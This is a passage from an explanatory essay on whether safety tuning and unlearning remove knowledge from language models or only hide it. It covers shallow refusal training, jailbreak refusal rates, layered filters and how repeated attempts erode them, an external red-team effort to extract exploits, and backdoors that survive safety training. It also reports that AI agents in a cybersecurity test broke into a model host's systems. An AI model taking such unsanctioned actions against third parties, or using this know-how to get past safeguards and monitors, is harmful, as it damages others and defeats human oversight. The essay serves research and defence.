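Later work supports the general picture in larger models. In 2025, Du and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 before and after tuning and found that the places that carried simple facts hardly moved, but nobody had tried to suppress those facts. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber are also consistent with this picture for a leading commercial model, but they concern only its behaviour. We can't infer from a wrapper of a dozen units in a letter-counting model how complicated the equivalent would be in Sol.

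### Safety in the first few words

A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has four tokens, each with a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 66%. If tuning cuts only the first token to 1%, the probability of the whole answer falls to 0.7%, even though the model would continue from that token just as before. Refusal training can therefore appear to succeed by changing little more than the opening of an answer.

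*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) compared base and safety-tuned versions of two families of open-weight models, Llama 2 and Gemma, token by token. It found that safety tuning mostly affected the first few tokens of a response and had a much weaker effect after that. The paper connects this to several known ways that safety tuning fails.

Qi and colleagues chose those models because their safety tuning was the closest available to what leading companies used at the time. Developers have since tried to extend the effect further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes Staged-Competence, a method that introduces training examples in a planned order. The researchers measured how strongly tuning suppressed each of the first 128 tokens in 200 answers that the model should reject. Across three models, total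 suppression was about three times as large as with standard DPO. Between tokens 20 and 100, where the earlier effect had mostly faded, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the researchers' scale. The models also held up better against one known type of attack.

This improves refusals, but it shows only that the model suppresses the answer better. A model that resists giving an answer as firmly at token 80 as at token 1 may still have the whole answer in its weights. A relearning test checks for this by fine-tuning the model to see what comes back.

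*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, inserted it partway through an answer, and examined the model's internal activity at that point. A simple probe could tell harmful answers from harmless ones, and the separation became clearer the later the marker appeared. So the model's internal activity can carry a strong signal that the text is harmful even where safety tuning has little visible effect on the next word. The researchers used that signal to extend refusals to any point in an answer.

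Given their finding, "shallow" should describe only tuning's influence on the model's words, which may fade after a few tokens while information about harmfulness remains available inside the model. Tuning didn't necessarily create this information, since a base model trained on the same documents might also be able to distinguish a dangerous recipe from a harmless one.

OpenAI also reports progress on commercial models, although with its own tests. *Path to Astra* (2026) states that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get past a model's refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training methods. Astra is also better than Sol at finding and exploiting security flaws, so the higher refusal rate did not come from a loss of skill.

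### Does "easily undone" mean "unchanged"?

If a small amount of training can undo refusals and bring back the answers, the information was probably still in the model. But safety tuning may still have changed the model's dispositions, so these experiments don't show that it changes nothing inside the model, as people sometimes conclude. Similarly, a man who gives up swearing has changed his habits, even though he still knows the words and friends may be able to get him swearing again in an evening.

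The toxicity experiment shows why the two questions need separate answers. Lee and colleagues found that the toxic units were intact, but that prompts known to draw out toxic language now activated them less. This physical change in the network altered what the model wrote across more than a thousand test prompts. Deleting the units would not necessarily have been better, because a model that had lost all information about insults might be unable to recognise one, or to explain to a learner of English why a word is rude.

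The size of a change in the weights is also a poor guide to its effect on outputs. In GPT-2, changes too small to notice in any single set of weights more than halved the toxicity score.

Tuning can also change a model's dispositions without removing its knowledge. In the comparison by Du and colleagues, the facts stayed in place but the pattern associated with refusing changed. A trained disposition can still depend heavily on circumstances. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without its production filters on single requests that were clearly harmful. Through the programming interface, with no added instructions, 94.67% of its responses were harmless. On Anthropic's own website, where a standing set of instructions accompanies every conversation, the figure was 99.53%. The share of responses that failed the test therefore fell from 5.33% to 0.47% with no change to the weights. Anthropic says it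 grades this test strictly, and many of the failing responses discouraged the harmful activity but gave too much practical detail.

OpenAI uses the same flexibility. It trained Astra with a second, more cautious refusal boundary, which the company can switch on for accounts that seem risky. With the same weights, Astra can therefore help one user with a borderline security task and refuse to help another. This hardly seems like a change in what Astra knows, though both tendencies come from its training.

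Safety training isn't guaranteed to reach the dispositions that matter most. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that bad behaviour they had deliberately implanted in models survived safety training. Unwanted attitudes, such as stereotypes, might also persist behind polite answers. Researchers have to test case by case whether tuning has changed a given disposition or only its usual expression, and how easily a refusal can be undone doesn't settle the question.

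### When hiding knowledge may be enough

A developer of a closed model can reasonably argue that it doesn't need to remove harmful knowledge from the model. Its users never have the weights, so they can get dangerous help only through the model's replies. The developer can filter and record those replies, close the accounts of people who misuse them, and train the model to refuse dangerous requests.

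For biological and chemical risks, OpenAI expects that a malicious user would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so one leaked answer would rarely be enough. It therefore argues that refusals, blocks and bans need only make the whole project slow and difficult. OpenAI also trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same request.

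Rough arithmetic shows the value of combining refusals with an output filter. If a model refuses 91.5% of jailbreak attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. A hypothetical filter that catches 95% of the answers that get past the refusals would cut that chance to about 4%. Over a hundred attempts it rises to 35%, so closing the account early helps a great deal. These figures are optimistic, because real attackers learn from their failures and can open new accounts. OpenAI thinks there are probably some jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request.

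Outside testing gives some support to the claim that the layers work. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get working exploits for known flaws out of Fable 5.1. It got none from the model alone, but four sessions ended with a working exploit that drew partly on the model's answers. Anthropic says its safeguards are extremely difficult but not impossible to bypass.

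Keeping the knowledge also has advantages. The skills that let a model attack a computer system also help defenders find and repair its weaknesses, and much the same is true of biology. If a company conceals those skills instead of removing them, it can decide who gets help, such as the security workers in Daybreak Blue or the life scientists whom Anthropic vets for Mythos 5.1, and it can change that decision later.

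However, the argument depends on the weights staying secret for as long as the knowledge is dangerous, which is why OpenAI encrypts its saved copies of Astra and restricts access to them. It also depends on the safeguards running wherever the model does. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, which implies that they weren't in place during the test.

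That incident involved no malicious user. OpenAI now lists harmful actions by the model itself as a separate risk, both inside and outside the company. A filter that keeps dangerous answers from customers does little about this risk unless developers also filter the model's actions during training and testing. OpenAI has since added such monitoring, but acknowledges that the monitor for its public products may miss something or intervene too late.

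Suppression can be a reasonable safety strategy for a closed model even if it removes no knowledge. The developer has to defend the claim that its whole system of guarded weights, filters and monitoring will keep working, and a low rate of harmful answers is only part of the evidence for that.

### Why the same reply fails for open-weight models

Once anyone can download a model's weights, the developer can no longer enforce any safeguard outside them, such as filtering outputs or closing accounts. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* points out that people can run these models offline on their own computers, so the developers can't see what users ask.

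A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, but the person who downloads it can change the weights to remove them. In 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 open-weight models that people had altered to remove refusals, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News.

Deeper safety tuning makes refusals more stable against users who can only type requests, but someone with the weights can still train the refusals away. Qi and colleagues proposed a fine-tuning method that protects the opening tokens of a refusal, and a company that sells fine-tuning of its closed models could require customers to use it. But people who download a model's weights can choose their own training method, and they have no reason to choose that one.

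How dangerous this is depends on what open models can do. The *International AI Safety Report*, as cited by WXXI News, estimates that they are less than a year behind the best closed models. If that gap holds, skills that closed developers now suppress with filters and refusals could appear in downloadable models within about a year. To keep those skills from users, an open-weight developer would have to remove them from the weights or prevent the model from learning them.

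## Stereotypes and censored facts that tuning hides

Several years before ChatGPT came out, researchers studying gender in language systems asked whether a correction removes something from the system or only hides it. Prejudices and politically awkward facts are also safer to test in public than dangerous recipes.

### Debiased words that still grouped by gender

Earlier language software stored each word as a vector, a list of numbers calculated from the words that tend to appear near it. Words used in similar ways got similar vectors, so the vectors also reflected stereotypes. One well-known set completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

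Researchers measured a word's gender bias by how far its vector lay along the direction given by subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he". One debiasing method set the component along this direction to zero for words such as "nurse" that have no gender by definition. Another trained new vectors to concentrate most of the gender information in a single number, which users could then drop. By the researchers' own measure, both methods greatly reduced the bias.

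Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether debiasing had removed the gender information. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words from the original vectors and used a standard clustering program to sort the debiased versions into two groups by similarity alone. If the information had been removed, the groups should have matched the words' original leanings only about half the time. They matched for 92.5% of the words under the first method and 85.6% under the second, compared with 99.9% and 100% before debiasing.

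To see why, suppose each word is represented by two numbers, the first of which measures gender. "Nurse" is (−0.6, 0.8) and "receptionist" is (−0.5, 0.8). Setting the first number to zero moves both words away from "she" but leaves them right next to each other. So a program that screens job applications could still learn to treat the two words alike, and to favour men, without using the gender direction.

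Some of the grouping is harmless. "Bra" and "breastfeeding" were among the most female-leaning words, and any good set of vectors would keep them close together. But the pattern held for professions too. Under the first method, the correlation between a profession's original bias and its number of male-leaning neighbours fell only from 0.747 to 0.606, so the debiasing had removed one way of measuring the bias but left most of the bias in place.

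### What a dialect brings out

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*) asked a similar question about models tuned with human feedback, the training that rewards answers people prefer. They borrowed a method from linguistics in which volunteers hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers.

The team used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in Standardized American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its partner begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says this tends to be" and measured the probability a model gave various adjectives as the next word. Since the prompt never mentions race and the meaning stays the same, any difference within a pair comes from the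 dialect. Tests on unmatched tweets gave similar results. The researchers also used Appalachian English and garbled text to check that the models weren't just responding negatively to all non-standard writing.

In tests of 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the models associated African American English with adjectives such as "dirty", "lazy" and "stupid". They associated its speakers with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and least with jobs that need a degree, such as professor or economist. In invented trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for the standard dialect. When the prompt specified first-degree murder and offered a sentence of life or death, they chose death in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for the standard dialect.

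The trials are unrealistic because no court would try someone on a single tweet, and these percentages combine results from very small and large models. But GPT-4's decisions were skewed in the same direction as the other models' in both kinds of trial.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which was trained without it, with its successor GPT-3.5. The table gives each model's five strongest associations and their average favourability, on a scale from −2 to 2.

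| | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names African Americans | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy (−0.22) | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic (1.05) |
| Prompt contains only the dialect | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy (−1.15) | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious (−1.03) |

The journal article omits the minus sign from the first score. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), includes it, and only a negative score fits the test statistic in both versions.

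The models' overt associations improved sharply, while the small change in the covert ones could easily be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback hides racism on the surface but leaves it unchanged underneath. But they compared only one pair of models, and other differences between the two may have contributed. They also note that common human-feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. The covert prejudice may therefore have survived because nobody trained against it, and the result doesn't show that such training would fail.

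Later tests mostly find the same prejudice, but less often find it hidden behind polite answers. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) tested Claude Haiku, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini on 15 matched pairs of sentences. The models generally associated the standard dialect with words such as "smart" and African American English with words such as "lazy", most clearly in Claude Haiku and Llama 3.2. However, *Aligning to What?* (2025), a study of the limits of human feedback, found that every model also had unfavourable associations when the prompt named African Americans, so tuning had evidently not hidden much in those models.

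### Passing the direct test and failing the indirect one

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 did well on direct tests of prejudice. When questions lacked the information needed to answer them, the model correctly replied "not enough info" 98% of the time. Bai, Wang and colleagues then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words with social groups.

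A model has no comparable reaction time, so in the adapted test it writes one of two names beside each word in a list. The score is the share of stereotypically female words given to the woman, plus the share of stereotypically male words given to the man, minus 1. If the model gives Julia three of seven wedding words and Ben six of seven office words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or about 0.29. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means every word followed the stereotype. In one reply about race, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black".

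Using word lists, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight tuned models. In a second test, the models had to make decisions. For example, GPT-4 invented profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then suggested which of them should run a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. The models refused about 20% of these decisions but none of the word lists, so the trained refusals often weren't triggered. GPT-4 also showed less bias when the question concerned one person at a time. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect with dialects. The effect matters for hiring, which usually involves comparing people.

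*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) could better isolate the effect of tuning because it compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B. Tuning cut the model's agreement with openly racist statements from 49.6% to 8.1%. But on an indirect word-pairing test, the share of replies that linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons rose from 64.1% to 91.4% (an unbiased model would score 50%).

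The rise may be less alarming than it looks, because "black" is also a colour. When the prompt clearly meant colours, the tuned model's score was almost the same, at 93.6%. When the prompt used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the score was 38.5%, which leans slightly the other way. The team then examined the internal activity of a smaller Llama 3 model. Its tuned version represented "black" and "white" in the ambiguous prompts mainly as colours, while the base version represented race and colour about equally. Inserting activity associated with race into the tuned model lowered its biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%.

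Sun and colleagues think that safety training takes effect only when the model represents a question as being about race. If so, the tuning changed how the model processed an ambiguous word rather than deleting the stereotype or simply hiding it, and the change happened to bypass the model's safeguards. The 91.4% figure probably also overstates racial prejudice, since English associates darkness with bad things in many contexts unrelated to people.

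Newer models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test with 15 stereotypes on models from 2024 and 2025. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.589 to 0.181. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.130, while GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason by default, scored 0.413. Reasoning made almost no difference to the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3.

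The result for Claude is the most informative, because the researchers could turn reasoning on and off in a single model. The associations were still available with reasoning off, so reasoning had suppressed them without removing them. Reasoning had no reliable effect on neutral words that tend to appear alongside positive or negative ones, such as "restore" and "cause". Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may bring in values from the model's training, which cover race and gender but not verbs. They add that such models may still be biased in ways this test doesn't detect.

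### Is a stereotype something a model knows?

One can object that none of this concerns knowledge. "Black people are lazy" is false, so a model cannot know it, and a tendency to pair one word with another isn't a belief. Apsel and Jones describe a view that human implicit bias reflects patterns in what people see and hear, whatever they personally believe. That description seems to fit a model trained to predict text very well. Bai and colleagues warn against equating their scores with human ones, and they don't want a model with no such associations, because it might be unable to recognise a stereotype.

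A stereotype can do harm if it affects how a model treats people, even though it isn't knowledge in the way a recipe or a date is. Bai and colleagues found that in GPT-4, each additional point on the word test multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.68. One additional point would raise a 50% probability of such a decision to about 73%.

GPT-4 did both tasks in one conversation, and its decisions closely mirrored its word lists, so part of the link could come from the model staying consistent with what it had just written. The trials in the dialect study involved no earlier word test, and they still came out differently for the two dialects. Neither experiment measures what happens in a real hiring process, but they give an employer good reason not to rely on a model's polite answers to direct questions about race.

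### Facts that Chinese models withhold

The dispute about associations doesn't arise with political censorship, which concerns ordinary facts. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier research on what Chinese internet censors remove. They mainly target criticism of the state and anything that could lead people to act together, and a negative tone is the best predictor of removal. A sensitive subject may therefore be allowed if the text is positive about it.

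A model that says nothing about a banned event might never have learned about it, or might have learned about it and then been tuned to avoid it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) investigated this in DeepSeek, a Chinese model that shows its reasoning before its final answer. The researchers gave it 646 politically sensitive topics. Only 12, or about 2%, produced an error or an empty reply, so counting refusals alone would have revealed almost no censorship. They then compared the reasoning with the answers. The two agreed closely on science and historical issues but differed much more on COVID-19, social rights and environmental protests. They conclude that DeepSeek leaves out critical material and substitutes wording that fits the official line.

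Comparing a model's visible reasoning with its final answer is a fairly direct way to catch suppression, because the model can produce anything that appears in its reasoning. But the two can also differ for other reasons, such as the answer being shorter, so the size of the difference doesn't show how many facts were suppressed.

Another approach compares the probabilities a model gives to true and false statements, without asking it for an answer. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) compiled 31 facts on eight subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, with up to four versions of each, ranging from neutral to provocative. Each version pairs a true statement with several false ones of the kind a censored model would rate as more probable. After the neutral heading "Tiananmen Square events", a model with eight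 billion weights gave a higher probability to the true statement that the government had deployed troops against civilian protesters in 1989, by a margin of 17.96 on a logarithmic scale. After the provocative heading "Tiananmen Square legacy", it gave a higher probability to a false statement, by 17.56.

The first result is good evidence that the model had learned about the event. The second is harder to interpret because its true statement was about a different fact, the censorship of the subject in mainland China today. The model may have been suppressing that fact or may never have learned it. A fair test of tone would keep the fact the same and change only the wording around it.

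*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes using censored models to test methods for finding hidden knowledge. Its auditing procedure splits text on sensitive subjects into single claims that include dates and places and make sense on their own, so researchers can check which ones a model reveals. Facts about 1989 suit these tests because anyone outside China can look up the right answer and nobody is in danger if a method reveals it.

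### One technique for opposite purposes

Refusal training works the same way whether the rejected answer explains how to grow a virus or what happened in Beijing in 1989. Suppression can protect people from dangerous information or withhold information they have a right to, and a polite refusal looks much the same in both cases. When a model instead substitutes the official account of a protest, the suppression is even harder to notice because the user sees no refusal.

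If tuning only hides knowledge, someone may still recover it from the model's weights. That is dangerous when the knowledge is a weapon recipe, but it helps users when the knowledge is a censored fact. A reliable method of removal would be just as useful to a censor as to a safety team.

Outsiders could establish these cases only because they could test the models closely, though the access they needed varied. Bai and colleagues used only the models' answers, and designed their test that way because companies increasingly keep the internals of their models closed. Hofmann and colleagues needed the probabilities of particular words, which OpenAI's interface restricted for GPT-4, so they had to change their method for some experiments. Only Sun and colleagues, who had the weights of both the base and the tuned model, could trace a bias to the way the model represented a word. Apsel and Jones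 had no such access to Claude or o3, and could only guess why reasoning lowered the models' scores.

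## Unlearning: attempts to delete knowledge from a trained model

Refusal training and output filters can succeed without deleting any knowledge. Unlearning is more ambitious because it aims to remove a model's knowledge of one subject and keep everything else. If it worked, it would also protect open-weight models, because the dangerous knowledge would be gone even if someone trained away the refusals.

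Researchers usually prepare a forget set, which is text covering the knowledge they want to delete, and a retain set, which is text representing everything the model should keep. The retain set may be a sample of ordinary educational web pages. Unlearning methods differ mainly in what they do with the forget set.

### Three ways to make a model forget

The simplest idea is to run training backwards. Gradient difference increases the penalty for bad predictions on the forget set while reducing it on the retain set. The program minimises

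Loss = −Loss_forget + α × Loss_retain

Loss_forget is the model's average penalty on the forget set. It is subtracted, so the total falls as the model gets worse at predicting these texts. Loss_retain is the average penalty on the retain set, and it is added with weight α. When α is 0, only the first term is left, and the method is called gradient ascent. It often damages knowledge well outside the forget set.

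Some invented figures show what α does. Suppose the model gives "1948" a probability of 90% in a sentence about the WHO, for a penalty of about 0.1, and its average penalty on the retain set is 2.0. Suppose also that a change to the weights would cut that probability to 1%, for a penalty of 4.6, but raise the average retain penalty to 2.1. With α at 1, the change lowers the total from 1.9 to −2.5, so training would push the weights towards it. With α at 100, the change raises the total from 199.9 to 205.4, so training would push the weights away from it.

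The first term has no lower limit. The penalty is 4.6 when the answer's probability is 1% and 13.8 when it is one in a million, so training can always reduce the total by making the answer even less likely, at the risk of wrecking the model. The formula also doesn't specify what the model should write instead. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, point out that the lost probability can go anywhere, including to other wordings of the same fact. Making "1948" less likely might make "the late 1940s" more likely. The probability can also shift to an arbitrary wrong answer, which the model gives with high confidence.

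Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets the model's internal activity rather than its answers. Li and colleagues introduced it in the same paper as the WMDP questions. As a model reads a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers and passes it to the next layer. The developer chooses one layer and a random direction. On the forget set, training pushes that layer's output towards the chosen direction for every text. On the retain set, training penalises any change from the original model's output. Later layers therefore receive something close to noise when the text is about dangerous virology, and their usual input when it is about cookery.

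Yang and colleagues followed the standard recommendation for RMU and adjusted only three neighbouring layers. The other layers were unchanged, so any facts stored in them would remain.

A third method trains the model on wrong answers. For example, Deeb and Roger used a multiple-choice question about when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, with the options 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978. The right answer is 1975, so the developer trains the model on sentences that give each of the other three years, together with text from the retain set. Unlike gradient difference, this gives the model specific text to produce. But if the model consistently avoided 1975, someone could still infer that it was the right answer.

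According to *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025), Li and colleagues hoped that a model unlearned with RMU would lack dangerous knowledge even if someone got past its refusals. RMU's first results were encouraging. In tests by Yang and colleagues, it cut a small model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 64.6% to 25.6%, about what random guessing would get. The same model lost about nine percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but a version released by Li and colleagues lost only about one.

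### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

A score of 25% cannot show whether the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger designed an experiment that could determine this. They count a fact as removed only if the weights contain no information about it.

The researchers needed facts that nobody could guess from one another. Knowing when Juan Carlos became king, for example, doesn't help someone work out when the arcade game Pac-Man was released. They assembled three sets of facts that models learn in pretraining. The first covered major events of the twentieth century and their years. The second came from MMLU, with its subjects grouped into categories that had little in common. The third came from the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, after the researchers removed questions that tested a skill or relied on the same fact as another question. This filter was deliberately strict and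 kept only 785 of 3,260 questions.

They divided each set into five parts of 157 questions. Four parts (628 questions) formed a training group, T, and the fifth formed a test group, V. They then applied each unlearning method to all the facts in both groups, mostly using Llama 3 8B. They set the strength of each method so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on the knowledge it was supposed to keep.

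They then retrained the unlearned model on the correct answers to T, in six passes, and tested it on V. As with the founding years of other organisations, training on T could bring back facts in V that the model had only learned to withhold, but not facts it had lost.

Gradient difference and RMU both clearly lowered the scores, while training on wrong answers lowered them less. After retraining, all three models scored close to the original model on all three sets of facts. By Deeb and Roger's measure, at least 88% of the accuracy returned in every case.

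To check whether the unlearning had been too weak, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the historical dates until the model scored only 25% on the material it was supposed to keep. This ruined the model for most purposes, yet retraining still recovered many of the dates. They also retrained the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released, and recovered most of its lost accuracy.

Two further checks support their reading of the result. In the first, they made up a list of people and birth years that the model had never seen, then retrained it on four-fifths of the list. Its score on the remaining fifth never rose above 31.2%, so retraining on some of the facts teaches a model very little about the rest.

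In the second, they built a model that they knew contained hidden facts. They taught it invented birth years by adjusting only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% of them right. They then made it unlearn some of these by adjusting only the second half, so whatever the first half had stored was still there. Accuracy on the unlearned birth years fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden knowledge, at least when it is hidden in this way.

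Deeb and Roger cite several other papers with similar findings. In one of them, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues concluded that current unlearning methods are not robust and that much of the supposedly deleted knowledge can be recovered.

### How to read the recovery rate

Deeb and Roger's figure of 88% is a ratio:

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model on V after retraining) ÷ (accuracy of the original model on V after the same retraining)

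The original model gets the same retraining so that practice with the question format doesn't count as recovered knowledge. In a made-up example where the original model scores 0.81 and the unlearned model scores 0.72 after retraining, the recovery rate is 0.72 / 0.81 = 0.89.

This exaggerates the recovery, because every question has four possible answers. A model that had lost everything and only guessed would score 0.25, for a recovery rate of 0.25 / 0.81 = 0.31. Subtracting the guesser's score from both figures corrects for this:

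(0.72 − 0.25) / (0.81 − 0.25) = 0.47 / 0.56 = 0.84

The corrected rate is 0 for a model that guesses at random and 1 for complete recovery. The correction lowers the rate more when the original model was weaker. If the original model scored only 0.55, a recovery rate of 0.88 would fall to 0.78. Most of the knowledge would still be recovered, so the methods that Deeb and Roger tested fail even after the correction.

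Chance doesn't explain these scores either. Each score comes from two runs with 157 test questions, which gives a margin of error of up to about 5.5 percentage points. That is too large to rank the methods by small differences, but much smaller than the gap between the scores and random guessing.

A model retrained on 628 of the WMDP questions could learn to favour the longest answer, which may explain a little of the recovery on that test. But the models also recovered the historical dates, where length gives no clue because all four options are years.

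### Why invented facts are easier to remove

In one part of the experiment, retraining failed to bring back most of the knowledge after two of the three unlearning methods. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on birth years they had invented, then unlearned them with the three methods. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. Guessing would have given a recovery rate of around 25%, because the original model knew almost all the birth years. These two methods therefore seem to have removed most of the information. The recovery rate stayed high after RMU, which did not remove most of it.

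Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes only superficial, easily reversed changes, like the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found in small models. Real facts also appear in many pretraining documents, in different wordings and alongside related facts, while an invented birth year appears in a few similar sentences during one short training run. That run probably leaves less to undo, and it made the most recent change to the weights.

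Many earlier tests of unlearning used facts of this kind. A popular one, TOFU, has 4,000 questions about 200 fictional authors. Researchers teach a model the answers by fine-tuning, then try to remove them. The advantages are that nobody can guess the answers and that researchers can compare the result with a model that never learned about the authors. But a method can do well on TOFU and still leave a model's knowledge of virology almost untouched. Deeb and Roger recommend testing unlearning on knowledge from pretraining, which is what developers want to remove.

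The evidence on invented facts isn't entirely consistent. In an early version of Deeb and Roger's paper, retraining recovered the birth years. After a reviewer's question, they found that some names appeared more than once with different years, and correcting this changed the result. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, then ran the same kind of test on a closely related version of Llama 3 and removed the facts less successfully. Gradient difference cut accuracy only from 99.3% to 64.9%, and retraining raised it to 80.2%. So fine-tuned facts are not always easy to remove, and the result of the retraining test depends on how well the unlearning worked.

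### Does a correct choice mean that the knowledge is back?

All these results rest on multiple-choice scores, and a model can choose the right letter without being able to explain why it is right. In a small 2026 replication, altering the internal activity of unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B raised their scores on the WMDP biology questions. The replication then examined what two RMU-based models wrote about questions they had previously got wrong but now got right. The written reasoning supported the correct answer in only 40% to 47% of cases. In the rest, it was incoherent, contradicted the chosen answer or was unrelated to it.

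Multiple-choice scores therefore overstate how much usable knowledge returns, though by how much is unclear. Unlearning had also damaged the models' ability to explain their answers. Even on questions they had got right all along, their reasoning supported the answer only 60% to 63% of the time. Relative to that baseline, their reasoning appears to support the recovered answers about two-thirds to three-quarters as often. The samples were small, so these proportions are rough.

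The same replication also gives strong evidence that the RMU model retained the knowledge. Further training on school maths problems, which contained no biology, raised its score from 28.1% to 69.5%, compared with 73.2% for the original model. Those problems could not have taught it virology, so its weights must still have held information about the answers, even if much of the increase consists of correct choices with poor explanations.

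A malicious user, such as someone trying to grow a virus, needs coherent instructions more than correct multiple-choice answers. A model that has become confused about the subject may therefore be of little use to them, even if it passes a test. This is a reasonable defence of unlearning as a way to make misuse harder, but it doesn't show that the knowledge has gone.

### Newer methods and how their developers tested them

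Researchers have since proposed methods that they say remove knowledge more thoroughly. To judge that claim, readers need to know whether the researchers retrained their models after unlearning, and what data they used.

Guo and colleagues used the same test as Deeb and Roger. They argue that ordinary unlearning changes a few layers, which they call cover layers, and that these block knowledge still stored in other layers. Their method, block re-insertion, tries to reach those other layers. It first applies gradient difference to the whole model. It then estimates roughly where the knowledge is by measuring how strongly the forget set would change each layer's weights, and selects the groups of layers with the highest values. It puts each selected group back into the original model, which has no cover layers, and applies gradient difference to that group alone. Finally, it returns the treated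 layers to the unlearned model.

The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B on the filtered WMDP questions, on which the original model scored 65.6%. The last column shows how many percentage points above 25% the model scored after retraining, as a share of the same figure for the original model.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on T | Recovered, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
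| RMU | 29.9% | 64.9% | 98% |
| Gradient difference | 30.5% | 62.4% | 92% |
| Training on wrong answers | 26.2% | 52.2% | 67% |
| Block re-insertion | 29.2% | 38.8% | 34% |

Before retraining, all four models looked much the same. Afterwards, the model treated with block re-insertion recovered far less knowledge than the others, but still about a third of it, and about 29% on the historical dates. The method's advantage was smaller with another model, Zephyr 7B, which recovered about half of its WMDP knowledge. On the invented birth years, Zephyr treated with block re-insertion did no better than a model treated with gradient difference.

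Guo and colleagues got some puzzling results in side experiments that varied the number of layers in each group. In a few settings, retraining on correct answers made the model worse. In one case, its accuracy on the historical dates fell from 38.6% to 15.2%, well below chance. They count such cases as showing no recovery, but retraining may have damaged the model. A low score after retraining is convincing evidence that knowledge was removed only if the model still works properly.

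Yang and colleagues take a different approach. The ICML conference's summary of *Distinguishable Deletion*, which appeared there in 2026, describes the goal as an "unknown" state, in which the model chooses its words almost at random instead of favouring any answer. To train for this, they use a quantity called free energy. Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives each token v a score z_v, and the energy is

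E = −log Σ exp(z_v)

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The energy is low when at least one token has a high score. Training raises it on the forget set and keeps it low on the retain set.

Energy is an imperfect measure of whether a model has a preferred answer, because adding the same amount to every score changes the energy but not the probabilities. For example, two tokens with scores of 5 and 1 have probabilities of about 98% and 2%. Scores of 2 and −2 give the same probabilities, but the energy is −5.0 in the first case and −2.0 in the second. The probability of the forgotten answers also fell to very low levels, which is better evidence that the method works.

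The method also uses software to replace the model's high-energy answers with refusals. A refusal is more helpful than gibberish, but this step works like an output filter, and anyone with the weights could leave it out.

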